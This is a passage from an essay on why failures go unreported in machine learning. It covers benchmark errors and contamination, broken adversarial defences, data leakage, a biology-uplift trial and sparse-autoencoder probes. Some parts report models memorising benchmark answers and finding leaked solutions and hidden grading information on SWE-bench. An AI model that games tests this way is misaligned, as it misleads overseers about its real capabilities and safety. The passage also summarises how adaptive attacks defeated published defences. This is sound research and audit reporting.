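| False findings published | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| All findings published | 7.8 | 19.9 |

The hasty laboratory publishes about two and a half times as much as the other, including slightly more true findings, but 69% of its output is false, compared with 36% of the other's. These are the same shares as in the earlier example. A committee that counts papers will prefer the hasty laboratory, and so will one that counts only true findings, unless it also penalises false ones.

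After each round of research, the simulation removes the oldest laboratory in a random sample of ten. The laboratory with the most accumulated credit in another random sample of ten then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at an effort of 75 and ran the simulation for a million steps. Effort fell towards the minimum and the share of false findings rose. This happened because laboratories with less careful methods had more successors, even though no laboratory in the model cheats or changes its methods to publish more.

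Replication did not prevent this. In one version, laboratories could always publish a replication for half the credit of a new finding, and a failed replication took away 100 times the credit the original laboratory had received for that finding. The share of studies that were replications rose slowly from 1% to about 8%, but effort collapsed anyway. When Smaldino and McElreath fixed the share at 50%, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Heavy penalties can make careful laboratories better off on average, but some hasty laboratories are never caught, and they are copied because they have the highest totals.

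The simulation assumes the incentive exists, so we can't use it to estimate how strong the incentive is in AI. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many real committees try to judge quality. For evidence from actual research, they collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24%, and it did not improve between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated calls for larger studies. The model would predict this, although researchers could also have kept to small studies because large ones are expensive.

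Machine learning differs from psychology in ways that could either limit or encourage bad methods. Researchers often share their code, and people who want to use a method will run it themselves, so they may discover a bad method sooner. But a machine learning team can try dozens of variants in the time a psychologist needs for one experiment. Here, much of the "effort" in the model would consist of tuning the baseline and repeating training runs, and hardly anyone would notice if a team skipped this work.

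### Benchmarks that models fail

Failure reports are well rewarded when they show AI models failing a difficult new test. In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

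Both launches publicised failures of existing models, and the low scores helped the organisations that reported them. Someone who releases a benchmark claims that today's models can't pass it, and low scores support that claim. The new test also supplies the novelty that a report of failure would otherwise lack, and a low starting score leaves room for later records, each of which brings the benchmark more attention. But faulty questions also lower scores without making the launch look less impressive, which creates a temptation to overlook them.

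Those who set records then benefit too. QbitAI reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. Because the problems changed, this score is not exactly comparable with the earlier 5%, but a headline about the fall of a high wall could not have been written without that 5%.

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Although both scores were public, OpenAI (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a claim that only the 99.9% supports. The Next Web (2026)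 objected in an article headlined *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Benchmarks did not always have this standing. Schaeffer and colleagues write that NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because its organisers saw too few incentives to publish such work. They want a similar track for critiques for the same reason. The precedent suggests that a conference can change which work gets rewarded, though companies' need for new tests of their models must also have helped raise the standing of benchmarks.

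### Failure reports that win prizes

The field gives prizes for some bad news, so it does not simply dislike it. ICLR (2026) named *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* an outstanding paper. The paper tested 15 leading models of the time on tasks that a user would normally state in one message, with the instructions spread over several. Performance fell by an average of 39%, according to finisky's blog post about the paper, *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*. The models' ability to do the tasks fell by only about 15%, but their unreliability rose by 112%, so the main problem was that the same model did well on one attempt and badly on the next.

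*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) questioned whether many published algorithms for learning by trial and error were improvements at all, and it won an award, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. *The Leaderboard Illusion* itself appeared at NeurIPS. These cases show that a report of failure can succeed, though not how many similar papers reviewers rejected.

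These prizes also fit Karl and colleagues' view that the bias mainly affects failures of new methods. Comparable prizes are hard to find for methods that their own inventors couldn't get to work. But that distinction doesn't explain why the researcher who found the optimiser error saw no point in writing it up, since that was also a failure of an existing method. The prize-winning paper on conversations criticised 15 models, described a failure mode that others could study, and came with Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* code for repeating the test. The optimiser error concerned one paper, and correcting it would have given readers nothing new to use.

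The invented team's findings would probably fare differently from one another for the same reason. A paper showing that E and a dozen other methods all lose about nine points when someone else runs them, released with a tool for checking, would have a good chance at a leading conference. A paper about E alone would be harder to publish and would annoy E's inventors. The team has the least to gain from reporting that N failed to improve reading scores, because that failure affects nobody else, unless the team can explain it in a way that helps people working on other methods.

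## What happens when failures under attack or on new data go unreported?

If a team doesn't report where its method fails, other people will keep trusting it until somebody checks. Researchers have done enough of these checks to give some idea of the consequences in two areas: defences meant to protect image classifiers from attack, and test scores that people took as a guide to how a model would do on new data. There is little sign that the original researchers hid known failures. More often they had not found them, and had not made clear how little they had looked.

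### Attacking one's own defence

After Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could fool a network, other researchers proposed defences, which are changes to a network or its training that should keep it accurate on altered images. The inventors of a defence usually test it by attacking it themselves. They then report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This figure can be too high but, apart from chance, not too low. An image counts as safe if every attack the inventors tried has failed on it, so an attack they didn't try can only reduce the number of safe images:

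accuracy under the attacks tried ≥ accuracy under the best possible attack

A team can raise the score of a new defence by improving it, as with a new training method, but also by putting less effort into the attacks used to test it. Even scrupulous inventors are likely to overrate their defence, because they built it to stop the attacks they had thought of and tend to test it against the same ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also points out that a critic needs only one attack that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does.

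Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine papers claimed that the defence worked against an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences made the network's errors harder for standard attacks to find but didn't remove them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the other two, a form of training on altered images, performed as its inventors claimed. They had already run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend, which shows that people can test their own defence well.

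The correction was fast. Athalye and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2018 and presented it at a conference three months after ICLR, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. But testing took much longer to become reliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences. By then, nearly all inventors tested their defence with attacks designed for it, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still showed, without needing new techniques, that all thirteen defences did worse than their inventors had claimed. They contacted the inventors of every defence, and all but one team, which did not reply, accepted that the attacks worked.

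Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails. But they reported on all the defences they had initially chosen, without dropping any that held up.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that unreported failures were part of the cause. Earlier papers that broke defences had usually presented only the attack that finally worked, leaving out the failed attempts and how the successful attack was found. Researchers who wanted to test their own defences properly therefore had finished attacks to copy but little guidance on devising new ones, and many reused an attack that had defeated a different defence.

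A published warning can also create false confidence. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence might only be hiding its errors, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that inventors had started to wrongly treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In 2025, published defences for language models again did far worse in independent tests than their inventors had reported.

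### A second test set

A test set is a sample of examples that researchers keep out of a model's training. They use the score on it to estimate how the model will do on more data of the same kind. A model may do worse on a fresh test set for three reasons, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate as follows:

drop in score = effect of tuning to the old test + difference in difficulty + luck in drawing the new sample

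Recht and colleagues measured the drop for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They built a new test set for each by following the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions. Then they ran models from a decade of research on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and the 10,000 new ImageNet images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

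| Model | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. When allowed five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90% accuracy. Recht and colleagues equate this loss with about five years of progress.

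Luck can't explain drops this large with so many images. The obvious suspect was tuning, since thousands of researchers had chosen their designs by looking at scores on the same test. But in that case the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost the least. The order of the models hardly changed, and the CIFAR-10 scores closely followed a straight line:

new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

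Two models that scored 90 and 95 on the old test would therefore score about 79 and 88 on the new one, so the better model's lead would grow. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected for ImageNet, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

This is evidence against a strong version of the complaint about records. Even after ten years of picking the best of many tries, the old scores still usually showed which of two image classifiers was better. But anyone who expected a model to be right 83% of the time on photographs that another team had collected would have been badly wrong, even though that team had tried to copy the original collection.

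### Test data that leaks into training

Recht and colleagues studied benchmarks whose test images were properly separated from the training images. Many other studies lack this separation, so the model gets information during training that it would not have in real use. This is called data leakage.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 gene readings from each of 100 patients, and none of the genes is related to the disease being studied. Some will still correlate with it by chance. The researcher picks the 20 genes that correlate best across all 100 patients before splitting the patients into training and test groups. Because data from the test patients helped determine which genes were chosen, the model will predict their disease better than chance, but it will do no better than chance on new patients.

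Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, compiled the survey mentioned earlier of 294 papers affected by leakage. It includes only known cases, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all papers have the fault. They also examined one field themselves, civil war prediction, where researchers believed that complex machine learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical technique. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

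Their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), adds that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Reviewers would have needed the code and data, or a much fuller account of how the researchers had handled them. The preprint lists surveys of such errors from as early as 2012. A November 2025 review of cancer research, *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, still calls leakage a recurring problem. Researchers in one field often don't seem to learn from corrections in another.

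The COVID-19 pandemic led to a rush of similar work. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. A search for papers from January to early October 2020 returned 2,212 results, of which 319 remained after full-text screening. Only 61 were documented well enough for a detailed review, and none of the models was fit for clinical use. The version published in 2021 covers 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

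The papers themselves were much more encouraging. For the commonest kinds of network, they reported accuracies of 88% to 99% on X-rays. Roberts and colleagues found several reasons to distrust such figures:

- Some teams compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not. A network can score well on these images by telling adults from children.
- In 47 of the 61 papers, the test images came from the same source as the training images. Thirteen teams said they had used an outside source, but one of them had not realised that it contained their own training data.
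- Of the 215 deep learning papers that failed the quality check, 132 didn't properly explain how the team had chosen its final model, so readers couldn't tell whether it was the best of many tries.

Of the 37 deep learning papers that passed the check, 22 did not adequately report their limitations or possible biases.

### Auditing the tests of language models

Language models train on text from much of the public internet, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, a form of leakage. The benchmark itself can also have wrong answers or unfair questions.

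Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of the problem, changes the code, and passes if the code then satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 problems from an older version for unfair ones. AI companies began quoting their scores on it whenever they launched a model.

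Outsiders soon found that some passes were undeserved. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined an early coding agent and found that in some cases the problem description already contained the solution, and in others the tests had accepted a wrong answer. Excluding the suspicious passes lowered the agent's score from 22.4% to 10.0%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reported a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where scores fell by an average of 4.5 points when the researchers ran all the tests that the software's developers had written.

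OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit that looked mainly for the opposite error, correct solutions that the tests rejected. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. The engineers didn't review the problems that o3 solved reliably, which is where most undeserved passes would be.

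OpenAI did report one finding suggesting that scores were too high. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some problems, so they must have seen those problems in training. Later scores are consistent with this. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 97.00% by September 2026, which leaves 15 failures. If the problems had not changed, the leading model passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the answers or become good at guessing what the tests required.

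OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) warns that contamination can't account for the whole gap, because the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also longer and harder. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen to 80.3%.

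In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. In May, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* had already reported an audit by Datacurve that found the benchmark's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the trials Datacurve reviewed.

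The auditors disagree about which fault is most common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which the main problem was overly lenient tests. OpenAI's engineers found this problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, but they reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter flagged and could have missed lenient tests among the other 445. A weakness of the LessWrong audit is that it seems to rely at least partly on a language model's judgement.

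### Who published the audits, and when

OpenAI published each of its audits when the best scores were around 80%. By then, faulty problems accounted for a growing share of the remaining failures, and a company whose models are close to the top of a benchmark has an interest in showing that the benchmark caused those failures. OpenAI had less reason to look for faulty problems while scores were rising quickly. Datacurve also had a motive, because it published its criticism while launching a rival benchmark.

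These motives don't make the findings wrong. OpenAI also published some uncomfortable details, including evidence that its own model had memorised answers and the withdrawal of advice given five months earlier. But an auditor's interests can affect which errors it looks for. Independent researchers examined passes and found that scores were too high, while OpenAI started with failures and found that scores were too low.

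The history of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is harder to explain by self-interest. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024), which announced the benchmark, reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

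The errors had made models look worse at mathematics than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking stayed similar. Epoch gained little by announcing that its first estimate of the error rate had been so far off. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and owned many of the questions, and its models benefited from the correction, but so did its competitors' models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took first place.

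Epoch AI was slower to disclose OpenAI's role. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it and didn't have that permission when the benchmark launched. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement.

Other benchmarks have high error rates too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks in which a model must write code and prove it correct. The audit flagged 81 of the tasks for flaws in the official specification, which states what the code should do.

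### Language models on fresh problems

Correcting a benchmark doesn't remove contamination, because models can memorise the corrected answers too. Researchers can test for memorisation by comparing familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models located the relevant file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but only up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark. This suggests that memory helps, although the outside files may also have been harder to locate. *Beyond Passing Tests* mentions an audit of SWE-bench Pro in which models could find leaked solutions and hidden grading information. They did "substantially worse" once the auditors removed these.

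An agent that can search the web may find a benchmark problem's solution online instead of recalling it from training. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes a check for this. Researchers ran two web searches for each of 20 problems from a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified and looked for the problem or its solution in the top ten results. They treated a hit only as a reason to investigate further, and they recorded the answer as unknown where evidence was missing.

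The safest approach is to keep writing new problems. Two coding benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, still get them. LiveCodeBench Pro used to get new ones every quarter, but its last are from July to September 2025, so it offers little protection when testing models trained on later data.

A different kind of test can also make AI systems look less capable. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the two parts of the corrected FrontierMath. That same month, mathematicians gave AI systems a test that required full proofs and paid experts to grade them. Scientific American's headline was *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because FrontierMath checks only the final answer, and a model can reach a correct answer without being able to prove it.

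### What the delay cost

Somebody found the errors in every one of these cases, usually somebody within the field and often within two years. But we know about these cases because somebody checked, so they don't show how many failed defences or leaky studies nobody has re-examined. Checking also takes a lot of work. Tramèr and colleagues say that a proper attack has to be worked out by hand for each defence, and OpenAI needed several rounds of human review to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified. AI tools have reduced some of this work, but the audits of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath still needed people to confirm the results.

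Many researchers claimed that their defence worked even better when combined with training on altered images. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than that training alone, so anyone who adopted one of the weaker combinations did extra work and got less protection.

Even a delay of a few months mattered for the COVID-19 models, because hospitals most needed help during those months. Roberts and colleagues assessed the papers but not patient outcomes, so their review is evidence of wasted effort but not of harm. A correction may also fail to reach the people who rely on the original claim. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research that found that studies that fail to replicate tend to be cited more than studies that replicate.

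Faulty benchmarks can affect decisions about safety. OpenAI uses measurements of coding ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs, and acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. Scores that are too low are more dangerous than scores that are too high, because a company could release a model more capable than it realises. FrontierMath scores were too low for about 19 months. There is no evidence here that low scores led any company to make a wrong decision, but the same error would matter more in tests for misuse, such as those measuring whether AI helps people with dangerous biology.

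More candid papers would have prevented some of this harm. A team can easily write that all its X-rays came from one source, or list the attacks it tried without success. Candour would have helped less with leakage, because most researchers who make that mistake don't know they have made it.

Reporting a failure isn't always enough, either. *SWE-Bench+* described undeserved passes on SWE-bench Verified two months after the benchmark's release, but AI companies kept advertising their scores for another 16 months, until OpenAI told them to stop.

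## When is a negative result evidence?

A method can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. If the invented team's method N does not beat E at reading, the cause may be a coding error, poor settings, or a test too small to show a real gain. Readers who can't tell whether the method or the experiment was at fault might abandon a good idea.

Karl and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal: "Knowing a method does not work in a specific setting has limited value." On this view, a success is worth more because a failure may come from bad tuning, the wrong test problems or faulty code. They reply that a small gain can just as easily come from one lucky setting or a favourable choice of datasets. They think what matters is how careful the experiment was, whatever its result. They do accept that heavy tuning and extra computing power are more often behind successes, while coding errors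 are more often behind failures.

Karl and colleagues answer three other objections in much the same way. The first is that negative results would lower the quality of published research. They reply that reviewers should reject weak papers of either kind, and that most papers should still report successes. The other two are that researchers might start chasing some new sign of merit in place of performance, or publish only fashionable failures. They reply that both problems already exist with successes. All these replies rely on reviewers to catch bad experiments, which is hard to do when nobody could have found the leakage in the civil war studies by reading the papers.

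### Bugs and weak baselines

We can use the earlier example, in which 100 of 1,000 ideas work, to see how similar successes and failures are. Consider two hypothetical cases. In the first, 30% of the tests contain a bug that makes any idea fail. In the second, there are no bugs but, as before, weak baselines let 20% of the bad ideas pass instead of 5%.

| | Successes that are wrong | Failures that are wrong |
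|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 36% | 2.3% |
| Bugs in 30% of tests | 36% | 4.8% |
| Weak baselines | 69% | 2.7% |

Karl and colleagues are right that both positive and negative results are vulnerable, but to different faults. Bugs of this sort double the share of negative results that are wrong and don't affect the reliability of positive ones. Weak baselines mainly affect positive results, nearly doubling the share that are wrong, and hardly change the share of negative results that are wrong.

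The failures look far more reliable than the successes mainly because nine in ten ideas were bad to begin with. Seeing an idea fail raises the probability that it is bad from 90% to 97.7%, whereas seeing one succeed raises the probability that it works from 10% to 64%. The objection is right that readers usually learn less from one more failed idea than from one more success.

The reverse is true of methods people already trust. If readers are 90% sure a method works, another success takes them to 99%, while a failure in the same test takes them to 65%. This may be another reason why failures of existing methods are better received than failures of new ones.

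One working example, which other people can rerun, is enough to show that a method can work, but no number of failed attempts shows that it can't, because somebody might still find a setting where it does. A team with a negative result can make a narrower claim, for example that N did not beat E at reading with this model after 20 attempts at tuning.

### What a useful report of failure contains

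A negative result is evidence only if the test had a good chance of detecting any gain worth having. With 1,000 reading questions, the invented team would detect a true gain of two points only about 18% of the time, assuming the two runs are independent. To detect it 80% of the time, the team would need about 7,400 questions.

The team should also report the range of effects that fit its data, not just that the difference was not significant. For reading, that range was about four points worse to three points better. It includes a gain of two points but not a gain of five, so the test settles the matter only if users would need the larger gain to switch methods.

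A positive control is a case in which the experiment should succeed. The team could run a method known to beat E at reading through the same test. If the known gain doesn't appear, the team should suspect its software or its questions. If the gain does appear, N's failure is more likely due to N itself.

Teams also need to record their tuning, including how many settings they tried for each method. The deepfake detector described earlier shows why. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* traces the detector's apparent deficit partly to comparisons between models that differed in size and in how the researchers had varied the training images. The researchers noticed this only because they matched the models on both before trusting the comparison.

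Karl and colleagues want authors to release their code. They think this is even more important for failures than for successes, because readers need to check that a surprising failure wasn't just caused by poor programming. They also want authors to explain why the method failed. Those who can't explain it fully should offer an intuition and some questions for others to pursue, or at least say whether the cause is worth finding. They see little point in publishing a failure that everyone would have predicted. Qiu adds that reviewers should ask whether a negative result changes what researchers understand or do next.

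### AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

Some of these conditions are hard to meet even in an expensive and careful study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help untrained people do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. They used low-risk materials and recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks within eight weeks.

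The trial meets several of the conditions. Hong and colleagues registered the design before it began and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The people who judged the participants' work didn't know either, and the analysis code is public.

Four people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The result surprised almost all of the 77 people whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 17 virologists.

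| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The low completion rates also made the trial much weaker than planned. It would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference that Hong and colleagues assumed. But suppose that language models really double a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With about 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 percentage points. The normal approximation then gives

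chance of detection ≈ Φ(6.6 / 4.8 − 1.96) ≈ 28%

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. This replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and raises the chance to about 39%. Their own figure is 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect, and 73% for a tripling.

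If language models truly doubled completions, the group with language models would average about ten. But with five in the other group, a significant result would have required about 13. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, even by the one-sided test, would need about 250 people in each group.

The results rule out the expected benefit when it is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with language models to about 7 points better. This excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecasts implied and the 22-point gain in the planning assumption. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with language models slightly more than doubling the completion rate, as both the planning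 assumption and the median forecasts implied.

Hong and colleagues then combined data from all five tasks in the trial, which gave them many more successes to analyze. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for testing the original question.

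Other signs of a benefit also need careful interpretation. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, but the steps are not independent, because anyone who gave up early counts against every later step. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, 80% of those with language models succeeded at one of the core tasks, compared with 63% of the others. That difference is statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

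The trial also lacked a full positive control. A third group with an experienced tutor would have shown whether any help could get many novices through the tasks in eight weeks. If even a tutor had made little difference, the language models' failure to help would be much weaker evidence about the models.

Readers looking for either reassurance or a warning could find support in this result. The paper concludes that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" completion. That is a fair description of how many people finished, but it is too strong if it means that a doubling is unlikely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, is more guarded. It claims "some confidence" that there was no large effect and notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more completions in the language-model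 group would have put it ahead.

Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the paper, called the result very informative in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, because it surprised most experts and established how well novices do, which people had disagreed about. The second reason is better. Only nine of the 153 participants finished, so we can be fairly sure that these tasks are hard for novices with or without AI. Some of the surprise was about this difficulty, since most forecasters had also overestimated the group without AI.

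Righetti also warned that the trial covers a single scenario and may underestimate what the models can do. For example, two in five participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. People with some training could benefit before novices do, and a trial of novices can't detect that. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, so the result was already becoming outdated when it appeared.

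The forecasters changed their estimates only slightly after learning the result. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems about right for a null result from a trial with so little statistical power.

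The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues planned for ample statistical power, lost it by accident, and reported the loss. But a company that hopes to find no effect has little reason to pay for a larger trial, because a small one is more likely to produce that result.

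### Sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a failure with almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their test could easily have detected success, but they couldn't explain the failure.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept people understand. DeepMind's team had invested heavily in the technique and wanted to know whether it had any practical use.

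They chose the task of recognising harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models, including requests disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training data. They expected features to do well on new disguises, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation.

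The probe scored 0.999 on 3,850 new examples. A score of 1 means that it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Classifiers that used a single feature did much worse. Those that used several features matched the probe on familiar kinds of request but fell behind on new kinds, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The probe's score is a positive control because it shows that the activations contained the necessary information and that the test could detect success. The team also documented its attempts to rescue the method. It suspected that its autoencoders had seen too few conversations, so it retrained some from scratch on chat data and adapted others. This closed only about half of the gap. The team had hoped the method would work, so it had good reason to look for mistakes, which makes its negative result more convincing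 than the same result from a rival.

The cause is less clear, but the team suspected a mixture of three problems. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail. The autoencoders may have captured the right concepts imprecisely or missed some of them, which better training could fix. They may also have represented misleading patterns as clearly as the real ones.

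Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the team's conclusion, arguing that classifiers built from a few features might not do better on new data even if autoencoders worked perfectly. On this view, the experiment tested whether simple classifiers generalise well, and its failure is as much evidence about interpretability in general as about autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that a tool ought to help with tasks people care about, and that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. He added that the team had changed direction because of several failures together, not this one alone.

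Some of those failures came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared autoencoders with simple baselines on many more datasets and also found little advantage. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this preprint and the DeepMind report, so the studies are not fully independent. The preprint remarked that there were surprisingly few negative results on how useful autoencoders are in practice. The researchers would have had a positive paper if they had stopped at their first success. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about the project, describes how they were repeatedly misled by promising results until they found a stronger baseline and the gains disappeared.

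DeepMind's team moved most of its effort to other work but did not call autoencoders useless. The team had used one autoencoder feature to find that only the harmless examples in its data contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to look for question marks. Fixing this also helped the probe, so the comparison understates the value of autoencoders.

Later papers offer more specific explanations for the failure. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts people have already named but are good at finding ones nobody has thought of. That would explain both the failed classifiers and the discovery about question marks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supports the view that the autoencoders themselves are at fault. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading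 designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may be different, but a test with known answers can distinguish between explanations that the DeepMind experiment could not.

### AI tools and experienced programmers

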